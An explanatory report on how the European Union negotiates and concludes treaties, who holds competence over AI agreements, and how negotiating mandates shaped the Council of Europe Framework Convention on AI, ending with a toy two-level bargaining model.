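# Bloc negotiating mandates and the content of international AI safety agreements

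## How the European Union makes a treaty

The European Union is a bloc of 27 states that can make treaties in its own name, as a legal person separate from its members. The Council of the EU, in *International agreements and the role of the Council*, counts more than 1,000 agreements with outside countries and international organisations, on subjects from trade and fisheries to transport and science. Such an agreement binds the Union's institutions and all its member states, and the Union's ordinary laws have to comply with it. This appeals to a government that wants Europe inside an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), because one signature can commit 27 states. But that government has to deal with a negotiator whose powers, instructions and timetable depend on the Union's internal rules.

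### The institutions

Three institutions share the work. The European Commission, the Union's executive, drafts proposals for laws and negotiates most treaties. The Council of the European Union ("the Council") brings together one minister from each member state; it authorises negotiations and decides whether the Union will accept the result. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, passes most laws jointly with the Council and can refuse most treaties. Officials below the level of minister do much of the Council's work. National officials in specialised working parties go through a text first, and then the member states' ambassadors, who form the Permanent Representatives Committee, look at what remains in dispute. Only ministers can vote on a legal act, as the Council explains in *How does the Council vote?*, though ambassadors may indicate in advance how their ministers will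 vote.

Despite its name, the Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the European Union. It works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its members' governments take decisions in the Committee of Ministers. Its 46 member states include all 27 Union members, but the Union itself is not a member.

### The AI Act and the Framework Convention

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the Union's general law on AI. Parliament and Council adopted it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets common rules for selling, supplying and using AI systems anywhere in the Union, and those rules generally apply directly, without the need for national laws. The rules are stricter for riskier uses of AI. The Act bans some practices outright, and it requires providers of "high-risk" systems to meet obligations such as technical documentation, human oversight,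 cybersecurity and monitoring after sale. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) notes that the Act does not cover AI that serves only national security, military purposes or research and development.

The Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first legally binding international treaty devoted to AI. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to the AI auditing firm BABL AI in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Its parties accept general principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. They also agree to provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, to assess risks repeatedly, and to consider whether some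 uses call for a ban or a moratorium. These duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For the rest of the private sector, each party may apply the Convention's obligations or take other appropriate measures. The Convention does not cover national defence or national security activities. The parties follow up on how it is applied through a Conference of the Parties. The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) treats the Convention as an international baseline that the AI Act goes beyond. For example, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which the Convention does not explicitly require.

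### The procedure, step by step

The Union makes treaties under the procedure in Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), one of the Union's two main founding treaties. The Framework Convention went through every step of that procedure.

**Recommendation.** The Commission first asks the Council for permission to negotiate. (If a treaty is wholly or mainly about foreign and security policy, the Union's High Representative for that policy asks instead.) The Commission did this for the Convention on 18 August 2022. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) sought authority to open talks, negotiating instructions, and the Commission's nomination as negotiator. The Council of Europe's drafting committee had already held its first meeting in April, and its chair had circulated a "zero draft". The Commission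 could therefore describe the likely treaty in some detail, including extra measures for AI systems that posed "significant" or "unacceptable" risks.

**Mandate.** The Council replies with a decision, called the negotiating mandate, that authorises the talks and names the negotiator. The Council may attach negotiating directives, which are instructions on what to obtain or avoid, and may designate a special committee that the negotiator has to consult. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) describes how the AI mandate was drafted. The working party on telecommunications discussed the Commission's drafts on 8 and 13 September, and delegations sent written comments. The member state holding the Council's rotating presidency then wrote compromise versions, and the working party finished its work on them on 27 October. The Council adopted the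 mandate, *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), on 21 November. It made the same working party the special committee and, over the Commission's objection, confined the Commission to matters on which only the Union may make treaties. Parliament has no vote at this stage, but Article 218 entitles it to immediate and full information at every stage.

**Negotiation.** Article 218 contains few rules on the talks themselves beyond the duty to consult the special committee. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) describes among the Commission's aims a treaty compatible with Union law, consistent with the AI Act and open to countries well beyond Europe. The drafting committee approved the text at its tenth plenary session, from 11 to 14 March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May. Even after a text is agreed, any member state, the Parliament, the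 Council or the Commission may ask the Union's Court of Justice whether the envisaged treaty is compatible with the founding treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the treaty cannot enter into force until the negotiators amend it or the member states revise the founding treaties.

**Signature.** The negotiator proposes signature and the Council authorises it. The Commission proposed signature on 26 June 2024, and on 24 July the ambassadors agreed to hold the vote in writing. Under the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to adopt the Council Decision* (2024), governments had until 6 p.m. on 28 August to vote yes, no or abstain by email. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024) records 24 votes in favour and three abstentions. In a statement attached to the vote, the Commission maintained that arranging a signature is its own prerogative outside foreign and security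 policy, and cited a Court judgment of April 2024. The Union signed in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, alongside ten states, including the United Kingdom and the United States. It signed "subject to conclusion", so the Convention did not yet bind it. Article 218 allows the Council to apply a treaty provisionally between signature and entry into force, where necessary.

**Consent.** On 3 June 2025 the Commission proposed that the Union conclude the Convention, that is, agree to be bound by it. The Council needs Parliament's consent before it can conclude several kinds of treaty, including those with important budgetary implications and those in fields where Parliament and Council legislate together as equals, such as the single market, the field of the AI Act. In other cases Parliament only gives an opinion, and the Council may set a deadline for it. The Council requested consent on 29 July 2025.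 Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees handled the file together and approved it on 27 January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with eight abstentions. The two operative points of the resolution they sent to the full chamber gave Parliament's consent and had its President forward the position to the other institutions and to governments. The resolution did not amend the treaty, which could no longer be changed at that stage. The full Parliament voted on 11 March 2026, and the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records 455 votes for, 101 against and 74 abstentions.

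**Conclusion.** The Council then takes the final decision. It approved the Convention and two accompanying declarations on 21 April 2026, in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). In one declaration, the Union undertakes to apply the Convention's main chapters to private companies through the AI Act. The other defines the territory in which the Convention applies. The Union becomes a party, and its member states do not join separately.

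**Ratification.** Ratification notifies the other parties of conclusion, which is an internal decision, and establishes the Union's commitment under international law. The Union ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026 at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The Convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The Union's ratification counts towards the five but not the three. As long as the Union's member states do not ratify it themselves, those three must come from the 19 Council of Europe states outside the Union.

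Article 218 also applies after a treaty is concluded. When a body such as the Conference of the Parties is about to adopt acts with legal effects, the Council decides the Union's position. The Council may also authorise the negotiator in advance to approve changes to a treaty, if the treaty allows them to be made by a simplified procedure. That option could matter a great deal for AI, since a technical annex may need revision long before anyone wants to repeat the full treaty-making process.

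### Votes in the Council

The Council normally acts by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and those states must hold at least 65% of the Union's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. But blocking a decision takes at least four states, so the population condition does not apply when fewer than four vote against or abstain. The vote on signing the Convention had three abstentions and no votes against, so it would have passed even if the three abstaining states had been the Union's most populous members.

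In some cases every government has a veto. Article 218 requires unanimity when a treaty covers a field in which the Union's own legislation requires it, such as foreign and security policy, the harmonisation of indirect taxes, the Union's long-term budget and some measures in justice and home affairs. It also requires unanimity for association agreements, for certain cooperation agreements with candidate countries, and for the Union's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights. An abstention does not block a decision that requires unanimity, so a government with doubts can abstain without stopping the treaty.

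The subject of a treaty thus determines how hard it is to approve. The Framework Convention rests on Article 114, the Union's power to harmonise rules for the single market, which is also the AI Act's primary legal basis. It therefore needed only a qualified majority, along with Parliament's consent. If an AI agreement related exclusively to foreign and security policy, any one of the 27 governments could veto it, and Parliament would have a right to be informed but no vote.

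### Where the 45 months went

From the Commission's recommendation to ratification, the Convention took 1,366 days, or just under 45 months.

| Stage | Ended on | Days | Months (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to mandate | 21 November 2022 | 95 | 3.1 |
| Mandate to adopted text | 17 May 2024 | 543 | 17.8 |
| Adopted text to signature decision | 28 August 2024 | 103 | 3.4 |
| Signature decision to signature | 5 September 2024 | 8 | 0.3 |
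| Signature to proposal to conclude | 3 June 2025 | 271 | 8.9 |
| Proposal to conclude to Parliament's consent | 11 March 2026 | 281 | 9.2 |
| Consent to conclusion | 21 April 2026 | 41 | 1.3 |
| Conclusion to ratification | 15 May 2026 | 24 | 0.8 |

Bargaining with other countries took about 40% of the total time. More than half, 728 days (roughly 24 months), came after the Council of Europe had adopted the final text. The two longest waits in that period were the nine months before the Commission proposed that the EU conclude the treaty and the nine months before Parliament consented. During the second wait, the Council of the EU took 56 days to request consent and Parliament took another 225 to give it.

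Not all of this time was legally required. Article 218 prescribes no waiting periods, and in an urgent situation Parliament and the Council may agree on a time limit for consent. The institutions can also move quickly when they have a deadline. The Council of Europe had set the Vilnius signing ceremony for 5 September 2024, and the Council of the EU adopted the decision to sign 63 days after the Commission proposed it, eight days before the ceremony. There was no such deadline after Vilnius. The Union also does not look slow beside other signatories. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, with entries up to 15 June 2026, shows no ratification by Andorra, Georgia, Iceland or Israel, all of which signed on the same day as the Union. However, this is only one treaty, in a field where a majority sufficed and most of Parliament was in favour.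 A more contested agreement could well take longer.

### What a treaty partner has to reckon with

The procedure limits an AI agreement in three ways. The most basic is competence, the legal power to act on a subject. The Commission can negotiate only on matters that the member states have handed to the Union, and they have kept national security for themselves. In its decision of April 2026, the Council of the EU told the Commission not to discuss national security uses of AI in the Conference of the Parties. A partner that wants a clause on such uses has to seek it from the 27 national governments.

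The Commission cannot negotiate for the Union until it has a mandate, and ratification may take another two years after its negotiators accept a text. In that time AI systems change a good deal, and the governments that have to approve the treaty may change too.

The last limit is that member states have to agree among themselves on what the Union will ask for and accept, and then support one negotiator, even where each has its own seat, as in the Council of Europe. This can be convenient for the other side, which has one counterpart instead of 27. But a concession that the Commission's negotiator is willing to make may first have to go back to a working party in Brussels.

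## Which AI questions the Union can settle with other countries

Under the principle of conferral, set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), one of the two founding treaties, the European Union has only the powers that its member states have given it. The states keep the rest. The treaties' lists of powers do not mention AI, so whether the Union can settle an AI question with another country depends on which listed subject the question falls under and on the laws the Union has already passed about it.

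### Exclusive and shared competence

Articles 2 to 4 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) sort the Union's powers by how much room they leave to the member states. Where the Union has exclusive competence, a member state may adopt binding rules only if the Union empowers it to, or to carry out Union acts. Exclusive competence covers trade policy, the competition rules of the single market, the euro countries' monetary policy and the conservation of marine life under the fisheries policy. Where competence is shared, as it is for the single market and the environment, both the Union and the member states may adopt binding rules, but the states may do so only as far as the Union has not. If the Union repeals its rules, the states may legislate again. Research is also shared, but a Union research programme never stops a member state from running its own. Most AI rules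 concern the single market, so they start out as shared.

Under Article 216 TFEU, the Union may conclude a treaty where the founding treaties or a binding Union act provide for it, where a treaty is necessary to achieve one of the Union's objectives within its policies, or where a treaty is likely to affect common rules or alter their scope. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024), the Union negotiated the Framework Convention on the last of these grounds.

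The Union's power to conclude a treaty does not by itself exclude the member states. In a field of shared competence, the Council can decide, by the required majority, that the Union will join a treaty without them, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Joined Cases C-626/15 and C-659/16* (2018) confirmed. Where the Union has exclusive competence, the governments lose that choice and cannot insist on joining in their own names, which is why they contest exclusive competence so often.

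### How a law at home creates a power abroad

In the 1960s European governments were negotiating an agreement on the working conditions of lorry and bus crews, the European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA). The European Community, the Union's predecessor, had no express power to conclude it, but in 1969 it adopted its own regulation on the same subject. In March 1970 the Council settled a common line for the six member states to take in the talks. The Commission challenged this in court, arguing that the power to negotiate had passed to the Community.

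In *Judgment of 31. 3. 1971 — Case 22/70* (1971), the Court of Justice accepted that the Community's authority to make treaties can come from its own measures as well as from an express grant. Each time the Community lays down common rules to implement a common policy, the member states lose the right, "acting individually or even collectively", to take on obligations towards outside countries that affect those rules or alter their scope. Otherwise, a member state could promise Switzerland something about driving hours, and the Community would no longer be free to set them.

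So a shared competence can become exclusive when the Union uses it. When ministers vote for a regulation on lorry drivers or AI systems, power over treaties on that subject also passes to the Union, without a separate vote on the transfer.

The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, codified this doctrine in Article 3(2) TFEU. The Union has exclusive competence to conclude a treaty when a Union legislative act provides for it, when the treaty is necessary for the Union to exercise an internal power, or to the extent that the treaty "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Nearly all the litigation concerns the third ground, which repeats the wording of ERTA.

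### When a treaty "may affect" Union law

The Court of Justice explained how to apply the doctrine in Opinion 1/03 (2006). The Council had asked whether the Community alone could conclude a new Lugano Convention, which determines which country's courts hear cross-border civil disputes. The Court called for a comprehensive and detailed analysis, and found that the Community's competence was exclusive. *Opinion 1/03, Lugano Convention* (2006), a commentary on the ruling, describes a broader test than before. In earlier cases, the Court had mainly considered how far Community law had harmonised a policy area. It now also considered the nature and content of the planned agreement, to see whether the agreement could disturb the uniform application of Community law.

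The closest precedent for AI is the Court of Justice's *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2014), case C-114/12, because it also concerned a planned Council of Europe convention, in that case on broadcasters' rights. In December 2011 the Council of the European Union and the member states' governments had split the negotiating mandate. The Commission would negotiate where the Union had both competence and existing rules, and the member state holding the presidency would speak for the governments on everything else. The Commission, supported by Parliament, asked the Court to annul the decision. The Court did so, although five governments, including Germany's and the Netherlands', had intervened for the Council.

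The judgment sets a low threshold for exclusive competence. A treaty meets it if its commitments fall in an area that Union rules already largely cover, even if the treaty does not completely match Union law or conflict with it. Erlbacher (2017), in *Recent Case Law on External Competences of the European Union*, explains why no conflict is needed: a treaty identical to Union law on the day of signature still limits how the Union can change that law later. The governments had also relied on Protocol 25 to the founding treaties, under which Union action in a shared field covers only the elements that the Union act in question governs. The judges replied that the protocol concerns shared competence under Article 2(2) and does not narrow Article 3(2). But they required whoever claims that a competence is exclusive to prove it by comparing the planned treaty with the law in force.

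The governments then listed points on which the convention might go further than Union law, but most of these weakened their case. Union law gave broadcasters rights over wireless retransmission only, and the judges reasoned that extending those rights to cable or the internet would alter the scope of the existing rule. A new, technologically neutral definition of "broadcasting organisation" would affect all the Union rules that used the term. The judges disregarded criminal penalties because the preparatory documents did not mention them, so a government cannot keep its place in the talks by naming subjects that might come up later. Wolters Kluwer's *It takes one to tango*, a critical commentary, objects that the mere possibility of an effect on Union law is now enough to exclude the member states.

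An older exception covers minimum standards. In Opinion 2/91 the Court found no exclusive competence where both the Union's rules and the treaty set only minimum requirements. A state can then follow the stricter of the two without breaching the other. The 2014 judgment did not overrule the exception, although Erlbacher doubts that it fits the rest of the case law.

The Commission lost the Antarctic case in 2018, which concerned papers that the Council had sent, in the name of the Union and its member states, to the international commission that manages Antarctic marine life. One of the papers was a step towards a protected area in the Weddell Sea. As ClientEarth, an environmental law group, recounts, the Commission relied on both the Union's exclusive power over fisheries and Article 3(2). The judges found that the main purpose was to protect the environment, where the Union and its member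 states share power, and according to the Leiden Law Blog they saw no proof of an ERTA effect. They also found that the Union could not have acted alone there even with a majority in the Council. Some member states have decision-making rights under the Antarctic Treaty that the Union lacks, and excluding those states would have been incompatible with international law. Villani (2019), in *Riflessioni a margine della sentenza della Corte di giustizia*, asks whether this was a softer approach in favour of the member states, though it may simply reflect the burden of proof. The forum therefore matters for AI, because the Union may need member states to take part alongside it if an agreement grows out of an organisation in which they hold rights of their own.

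Lawyers still disagree about in how much detail to apply the test. The Council has tended to check a treaty clause by clause and to treat a single clause without a matching Union rule as grounds for bringing in the member states. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, who advised the Court in the broadcasting case, also wanted a detailed comparison of commitments. Erlbacher argues that the Court has rejected this approach, and that it defines the policy area by the treaty's main objective and treats an occasional unmatched clause as ancillary. Erlbacher is not a neutral reader, having a preference for far fewer treaties with both the Union and its members as parties. But the broadcasting case supports the argument, because the Court annulled the whole decision even though Union law did not protect signals before their broadcast.

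### The test applied to one AI clause

Under the Framework Convention, people should be told when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human. Erlbacher condenses the case law into a four-step checklist, which would apply as follows to a short treaty containing only this duty.

1. Define the policy area by the treaty's main objective. Here it is the transparency of AI systems towards the people who deal with them. "AI" would be too wide, and "labels on chatbots" too narrow.
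2. Find the common rules, including any that the Union can be expected to adopt in the foreseeable future. The AI Act already requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know it. A policy paper or a parliamentary resolution would not be enough by itself.
3. Ask whether those rules cover the area to a large extent. This calls for judgement about substance, and counting clauses will not do. The treaty and the Act regulate the same conduct. They would probably share a definition of "AI system" too, since the Act and the Framework Convention both take theirs from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).
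4. Ask whether the commitment could affect the rules. The Act waives the duty where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. A treaty without that waiver would extend the duty. A treaty with the same waiver would still prevent the Union from later removing or widening it on its own.

The Union would have exclusive competence, and no member state could sign the treaty without its permission.

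Small changes to the clause could change who has the power to agree to it. If it also covered systems that an intelligence service uses for its own purposes, the Union would have no power over that part. If the treaty and the Act both set only minimum standards that any government could exceed, the member states would probably remain competent under Opinion 2/91. If the parties agreed only to fund joint research on how well people recognise AI, the Union and its members could each take part.

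### The case for joining the Framework Convention alone

The Union's claim that it alone could join the Framework Convention has three premises: the AI Act fully harmonises the rules on AI, the Convention largely coincides with the Act, and the Convention may therefore affect the Union's common rules. The Commission made this argument in June 2024. The Council kept its structure but toned down the wording, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024) shows. Recitals 3 and 5 of the decision of April 2026 that concluded the Convention repeat the Council's version. (Recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the binding articles of a Union act.)

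| Step | European Commission, June 2024 | Council of the European Union, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act harmonises | "fully harmonised rules" | "harmonised rules, generally based on full harmonisation" |
| The Convention overlaps with it | Its scope "coincides" with the Act and other Union law | Its scope and substantive provisions "coincide to a large extent" with the Act |
| So it may affect common rules | Yes, under Article 3(2) | Yes, under Article 3(2) |
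| So only the Union should join | Yes | Yes |

**Does the AI Act fully harmonise?** Full harmonisation means that member states may set neither looser nor stricter rules on the matters an act covers. The Council's "generally" is more accurate, because the AI Act lets member states, for example, keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when their employers use AI. The Commission describes the Convention as a common minimum standard that parties may exceed, so where the Union's rule is also a minimum, the exception from Opinion 2/91 may apply. It could also apply to discrimination, since the two equal-treatment directives listed in recital 5 allow member states to give more protection. The argument for exclusive competence is therefore weaker for workers' rights and discrimination than for the Act's rules on selling and supplying AI systems. However, those rules make up most of the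 Act, and the Court judges an area as a whole.

**Does the Convention largely coincide with Union law?** The Convention and the AI Act both deal with risk assessment, transparency, record-keeping, oversight and remedies. Their exclusions also largely match. The Convention excludes research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, while the AI Act excludes research before a product reaches the market but not testing in real-world conditions. The match is not perfect, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) says the Act covers the Convention's principles and obligations "to a large extent", a weaker claim than its predecessor made. That extent of coverage is enough in law. The Council also does not rely on the Act alone, as recital 5 adds data protection, the Digital Services Act (the Union's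 law on online platforms), political advertising, product safety and liability for defective products. The broadcasting judgment allows the Council to combine them, because the common rules can be in one act or several.

A harder objection is that the Convention's purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whereas the AI Act mainly regulates a market. In Opinion 2/94, in 1996, the Court held that the Community had no general power to conclude human rights treaties, and the Antarctic judgment shows how much can depend on a measure's main purpose. The Commission answers that the two texts have the same aims, because the Act also sets out to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. That answer is fair for a treaty about one technology that the Union already regulates in detail, but it would be much less convincing for a general human rights treaty with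 a chapter on AI.

The easiest step is to show that the Convention could affect the common rules, because the two overlap so much and the Court's threshold is low. Article 3 of the 2026 decision strengthens the argument by providing that the Union implements the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and, where applicable, other Union law. This was only a recital in the 2024 signing decision, but the Council of the EU has now made it a binding article. Member states therefore may not pass separate national laws to implement the Convention, each with its own reading of it. And whenever the Conference of the Parties interprets a duty in the Convention, its view bears on how the Union applies the AI Act. But the argument still depends on the overlap between the Convention and the Act. If the Act did not cover a duty in the Convention, naming the Act as the means of implementation would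 not fill the gap.

Even where the Union's competence is exclusive, member states may also join an agreement if the Union empowers them to do so under Article 2(1) TFEU. Erlbacher calls this a real delegation of competence and notes that it is rare. Under the 2026 decision, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside the Union if the Union cannot obtain 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties. Exclusive competence therefore lets the Union's institutions decide whether the member states may join.

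### What the governments objected to

On 8 July 2024, twelve days after the proposal, *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported a clash between the Commission and member states over who had the competence to sign. Most governments did not expect the Union to be ready for the signing ceremony in early September.

The Council accepted the Union's exclusive competence for the Convention but added limits. Besides softening the wording, it inserted recitals on national security, votes in the Conference of the Parties and future agreements, none of which were in the Commission's draft. The dispute ended in a political bargain and a vote, without a court ruling on the Convention, so another government could raise the same objections next time.

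In a statement of 27 August 2024, which the Council of the EU attached to the result of the vote, Portugal welcomed the Convention but maintained that the matters at stake, particularly those the AI Act leaves out, were shared competences and fell outside Article 3(2). It also pointed out that the Convention only partly excludes national security. A state that uses AI to protect its national security must still act consistently with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions and processes.

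The claim about shared matters is hard to reconcile with the broadcasting case. The Union can still have exclusive competence over a subject that it left out of the AI Act, provided that it has power over that subject and Union rules largely cover the area as a whole. National security is different, because the Union did not leave it out by choice. Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The ERTA doctrine can turn a shared competence into an exclusive one, but it cannot create a competence that the states never conferred, however many AI laws the Union passes.

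Portugal's objection therefore has some merit, but it matters little for this treaty. The remaining duty on national security refers to international law that already applies, so the Union can plausibly argue that it promised nothing new on its members' behalf. The Council responded to the objection with recital 4, which keeps the Commission silent on the matter in the Conference of the Parties. But an AI safety treaty that created new duties for intelligence agencies or military laboratories would need the member states as parties, either alongside the Union in a mixed agreement or on their own.

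The AI Act, however, exempts systems only where their use is "exclusively" for national security. If a company sells the same model to banks and to an intelligence service, its sales to the banks remain under Union rules, and so within the Union's power to negotiate. The Court also held in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the retention of communications data, that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a state from Union law.

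### The next AI agreement, and laws that arrive during the talks

The 2024 bargain covers only the Framework Convention. Under recital 8 of the 2026 decision, the Union has to reassess the division of competence for any amendment to the Convention and for any other international agreement, "including in the area of AI". The Council added that the Union and its member states should both keep a "direct and active role". This adds little to the law, because the Court already requires a specific analysis of each treaty and a recital cannot amend Article 3(2). Its effect is political. The Commission cannot treat the Convention as a precedent that settles the matter, and a government that wants its own seat can quote this text. An outside country opening talks on, say, the testing of AI models cannot assume that it will face the same negotiator as last time.

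The Union's competence can also change during negotiations. According to Erlbacher, the institutions assess competence from the agenda when they open negotiations, and from the negotiated text when they sign or conclude the agreement. The Union may pass a law in between, as happened with the Framework Convention. The AI Act was still a proposal when the Council adopted the negotiating mandate, and Parliament and the Council adopted the Act 27 days after the Council of Europe adopted the Convention. By the end of August 2024, the Act was the main ground for keeping 27 governments from signing in their own names.

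Even a law that the Union has not yet passed can help make a subject exclusive to the Union, because the Court takes account of foreseeable developments in Union law. In *Green Network*, a 2014 case on renewable energy, the Court gave weight to a clause that required the Commission to review the existing rules and propose new ones if necessary. It is less certain that Commission proposals and reports are enough on their own. Member states argue that the Commission cannot make a subject exclusive just by announcing plans for it, and Erlbacher agrees that the Council first has to take a position.

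Suppose four member states are negotiating with Japan about safety rules for companies that rent out AI chips, and the Union then adopts a regulation on the same companies. The four can no longer conclude the agreement without the Union's permission. Japan must now negotiate with the Commission, which needs a mandate from a qualified majority in the Council. The 23 governments that took no part in the earlier talks also vote there. Concessions the four had already made may have to be agreed again, this time in the Council.

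The ERTA judgment shows that a late change of competence need not destroy a treaty, as long as the Council and the Commission are willing to work together. The Commission won on the principle but lost the case because talks on the road agreement were already well advanced when the Community adopted its regulation. In the passage reproduced by CVCE, a research centre on European integration, the judges found nothing to criticise in the governments' joint action, since telling the other countries at that stage that the Community had redistributed its powers might have endangered the agreement. The governments could therefore finish the negotiation together on the Community's behalf. The Court of Justice (1971) left the Council and the Commission to agree on how to cooperate.

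They are not always willing. In the broadcasting case, more than two and a half years passed between the split mandate and its annulment, though the delay did little harm because the group that was to draft the convention did not yet exist. A dispute over television did more harm to countries outside the Union. According to PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, plans to update the organisation's television convention stopped in 2011, after the Commission objected that it alone had competence in the field as regards the Union's member states. The 33 states that had ratified the convention included 13 outside the Union, which were left with an outdated text.

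## The negotiating mandate and what it did to the first AI treaty

Where the Union has the power to make a treaty, the Council's instructions to the Commission can further narrow what the Union asks for or accepts. Drafts of the instructions for the Framework Convention are public, so anyone can test how much the instructions mattered by comparing the drafts with the treaty's final text.

### Mandate, directives, political position and veto

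The negotiating mandate is the Council decision that opens the talks and fixes the subjects on which the Commission may speak for the Union. The negotiating directives attached to it set aims for the treaty and can specify how the Commission must keep the member states informed. The mandate for the AI treaty has only three articles, whereas the Commission's draft of the directives had 24 points.

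Ministers can also adopt a political position, for example in "conclusions" that describe what they want from a conference. Conclusions cannot replace a formal decision where the founding treaties require one. The Council used conclusions to set the Union's position for the 2015 World Radiocommunication Conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. According to the EBU (2017), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, the Commission objected, and the Court of Justice followed its reasoning in October 2017. For an outside government, a ministerial statement on AI risk is therefore only a hint of what a later mandate might contain.

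A mandate also does not guarantee approval. A negotiator who obtains everything in it still has no authority to sign. In Case C-660/13, which concerned a non-binding instrument, the Court held that a match between the result and the mandate was irrelevant to the decision on signature. A note by the Council of the European Union explains that, before signature, the Council has to assess whether the finished text still reflects the Union's interests.

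A single government can veto a treaty only where the Council has to be unanimous. Where a majority is enough, a government with a minority view has its best chance of influencing the treaty while ministers are still writing the directives and have some reason to accommodate it.

### How far the directives bind the negotiator

In 2011 Australia approached the Commission about linking its emissions trading system with the Union's, so that each would recognise the other's allowances. In January 2013 the Commission asked for a mandate modelled on an earlier one for Switzerland, but the member states wanted to be more closely involved this time. The Council's decision of May 2013 required the Commission to report in writing after every negotiating session, and at least once a quarter. It also provided that the special committee or the Council would, where appropriate, establish "detailed negotiating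 positions of the Union". Delgado (2015), a legal commentator, calls the directives and procedures very detailed. The Commission challenged the decision in court with Parliament's support, and eight governments intervened for the Council.

Poland defended the governments' case by arguing that only a result the Council can accept will become a treaty, so it is better for the Council to set limits during the talks than to reject a finished draft and damage relations with the other side.

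The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) sided mostly with the Council in *European Commission v Council of the European Union* (2015), case C-425/13. It described the Commission as negotiating "in compliance with" the Council's directives, which may include procedural rules on information and consultation as well as aims for the treaty. The Commission has to give the special committee everything it needs to follow the talks, including the other parties' positions, and the Council can demand the same information for itself.

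But the CJEU annulled the passages on negotiating positions. Article 218 gives the special committee a consultative role, so it cannot issue binding orders to the Commission. Even the Council, which may write directives, cannot impose detailed positions on the negotiator. The court did not say how specific a directive can be before it becomes a detailed position. An instruction to keep national security out of a treaty is probably a legitimate directive, while an order to offer only one particular wording at a given session probably is not.

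The ruling on information may matter more to an outside government than the one on tactics, because anything it tells the Commission in the talks can reach officials from 27 member states. A country that would share test results on a dangerous AI model with a few trusted counterparts may hesitate to disclose them in those talks.

The Council had evidently studied the judgment by the time it drafted the AI mandate. In 2013 the committee was to meet before each session to identify the key issues and "establish negotiating positions or guidance". In the October 2022 draft, it was instead to "identify the key issues, formulate opinions and provide guidance".

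Under the AI decision, the directives also "may be revised and further developed as appropriate", depending on how the talks evolve. The Council of the EU did not specify who may start a revision. The Commission maintained, in a statement that the Council of the EU circulated before the vote, that any change requires a Commission proposal. If so, ministers who dislike a concession cannot tighten the directives during the talks unless the Commission proposes it. No court has ruled on the point for this treaty. It could become important in longer AI talks, where a new capability may make the original directives look too weak or irrelevant.

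### Bargaining on two levels

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and also with the people at home who have to approve the result. He called the range of agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set". Negotiators can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

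A negotiator who can truthfully say "my parliament will never pass this" therefore has a good reason to refuse a concession, and the other side may have to give way. But if both sides are too constrained, they can't reach an agreement. The tactic also tempts negotiators to exaggerate their constraints, so their later explanations for making concessions may be unreliable.

In the Union, the Council writes the negotiating instructions before the talks and votes on the text afterwards. Parliament takes part only at the end, if the treaty needs its consent.

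### A toy example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that treaties differ only in strictness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that having no treaty counts as 0. Each member of a bloc has an ideal strictness *x* and prefers whichever outcome is closer to it. A treaty of strictness *t* is |*t* − *x*| away from the ideal, and having no treaty is *x* away. The member therefore accepts the treaty if |*t* − *x*| < *x*, which is true when *t* is above 0 and below 2*x*.

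In a hypothetical negotiation, a bloc's five members have ideal points of 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and their negotiating partner wants a treaty at 8.

If the bloc needs unanimity, the member at 3 caps the treaty at 6, because it would rather have no treaty than one above 6. If three votes out of five are enough, the members at 5, 7 and 9 can approve a treaty on their own. The most reluctant of them, at 5, accepts anything below 10, so the partner can obtain 8 even though the members at 3 and 4 do not support it.

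Now the bloc adds a directive that the treaty must fit its internal law, which is set at 5. If "fit" means the treaty may not require more than the law does, the cap drops to 5 under either voting rule.

| Rule in the bloc | What sets the cap | Cap on strictness | What a partner seeking 8 can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Member with an ideal of 3 | 6 | Just under 6 |
| Majority | Decisive member with an ideal of 5 | 10 | 8 |
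| Either rule, plus the directive | Internal law at 5 | 5 | 5 |

The directive matters most under majority voting, where it lowers the result by three points instead of one. It is also easier to remove than a veto, because the three members who would approve a treaty at 8 could vote to revise the directive, whereas nobody can outvote the member at 3 under unanimity.
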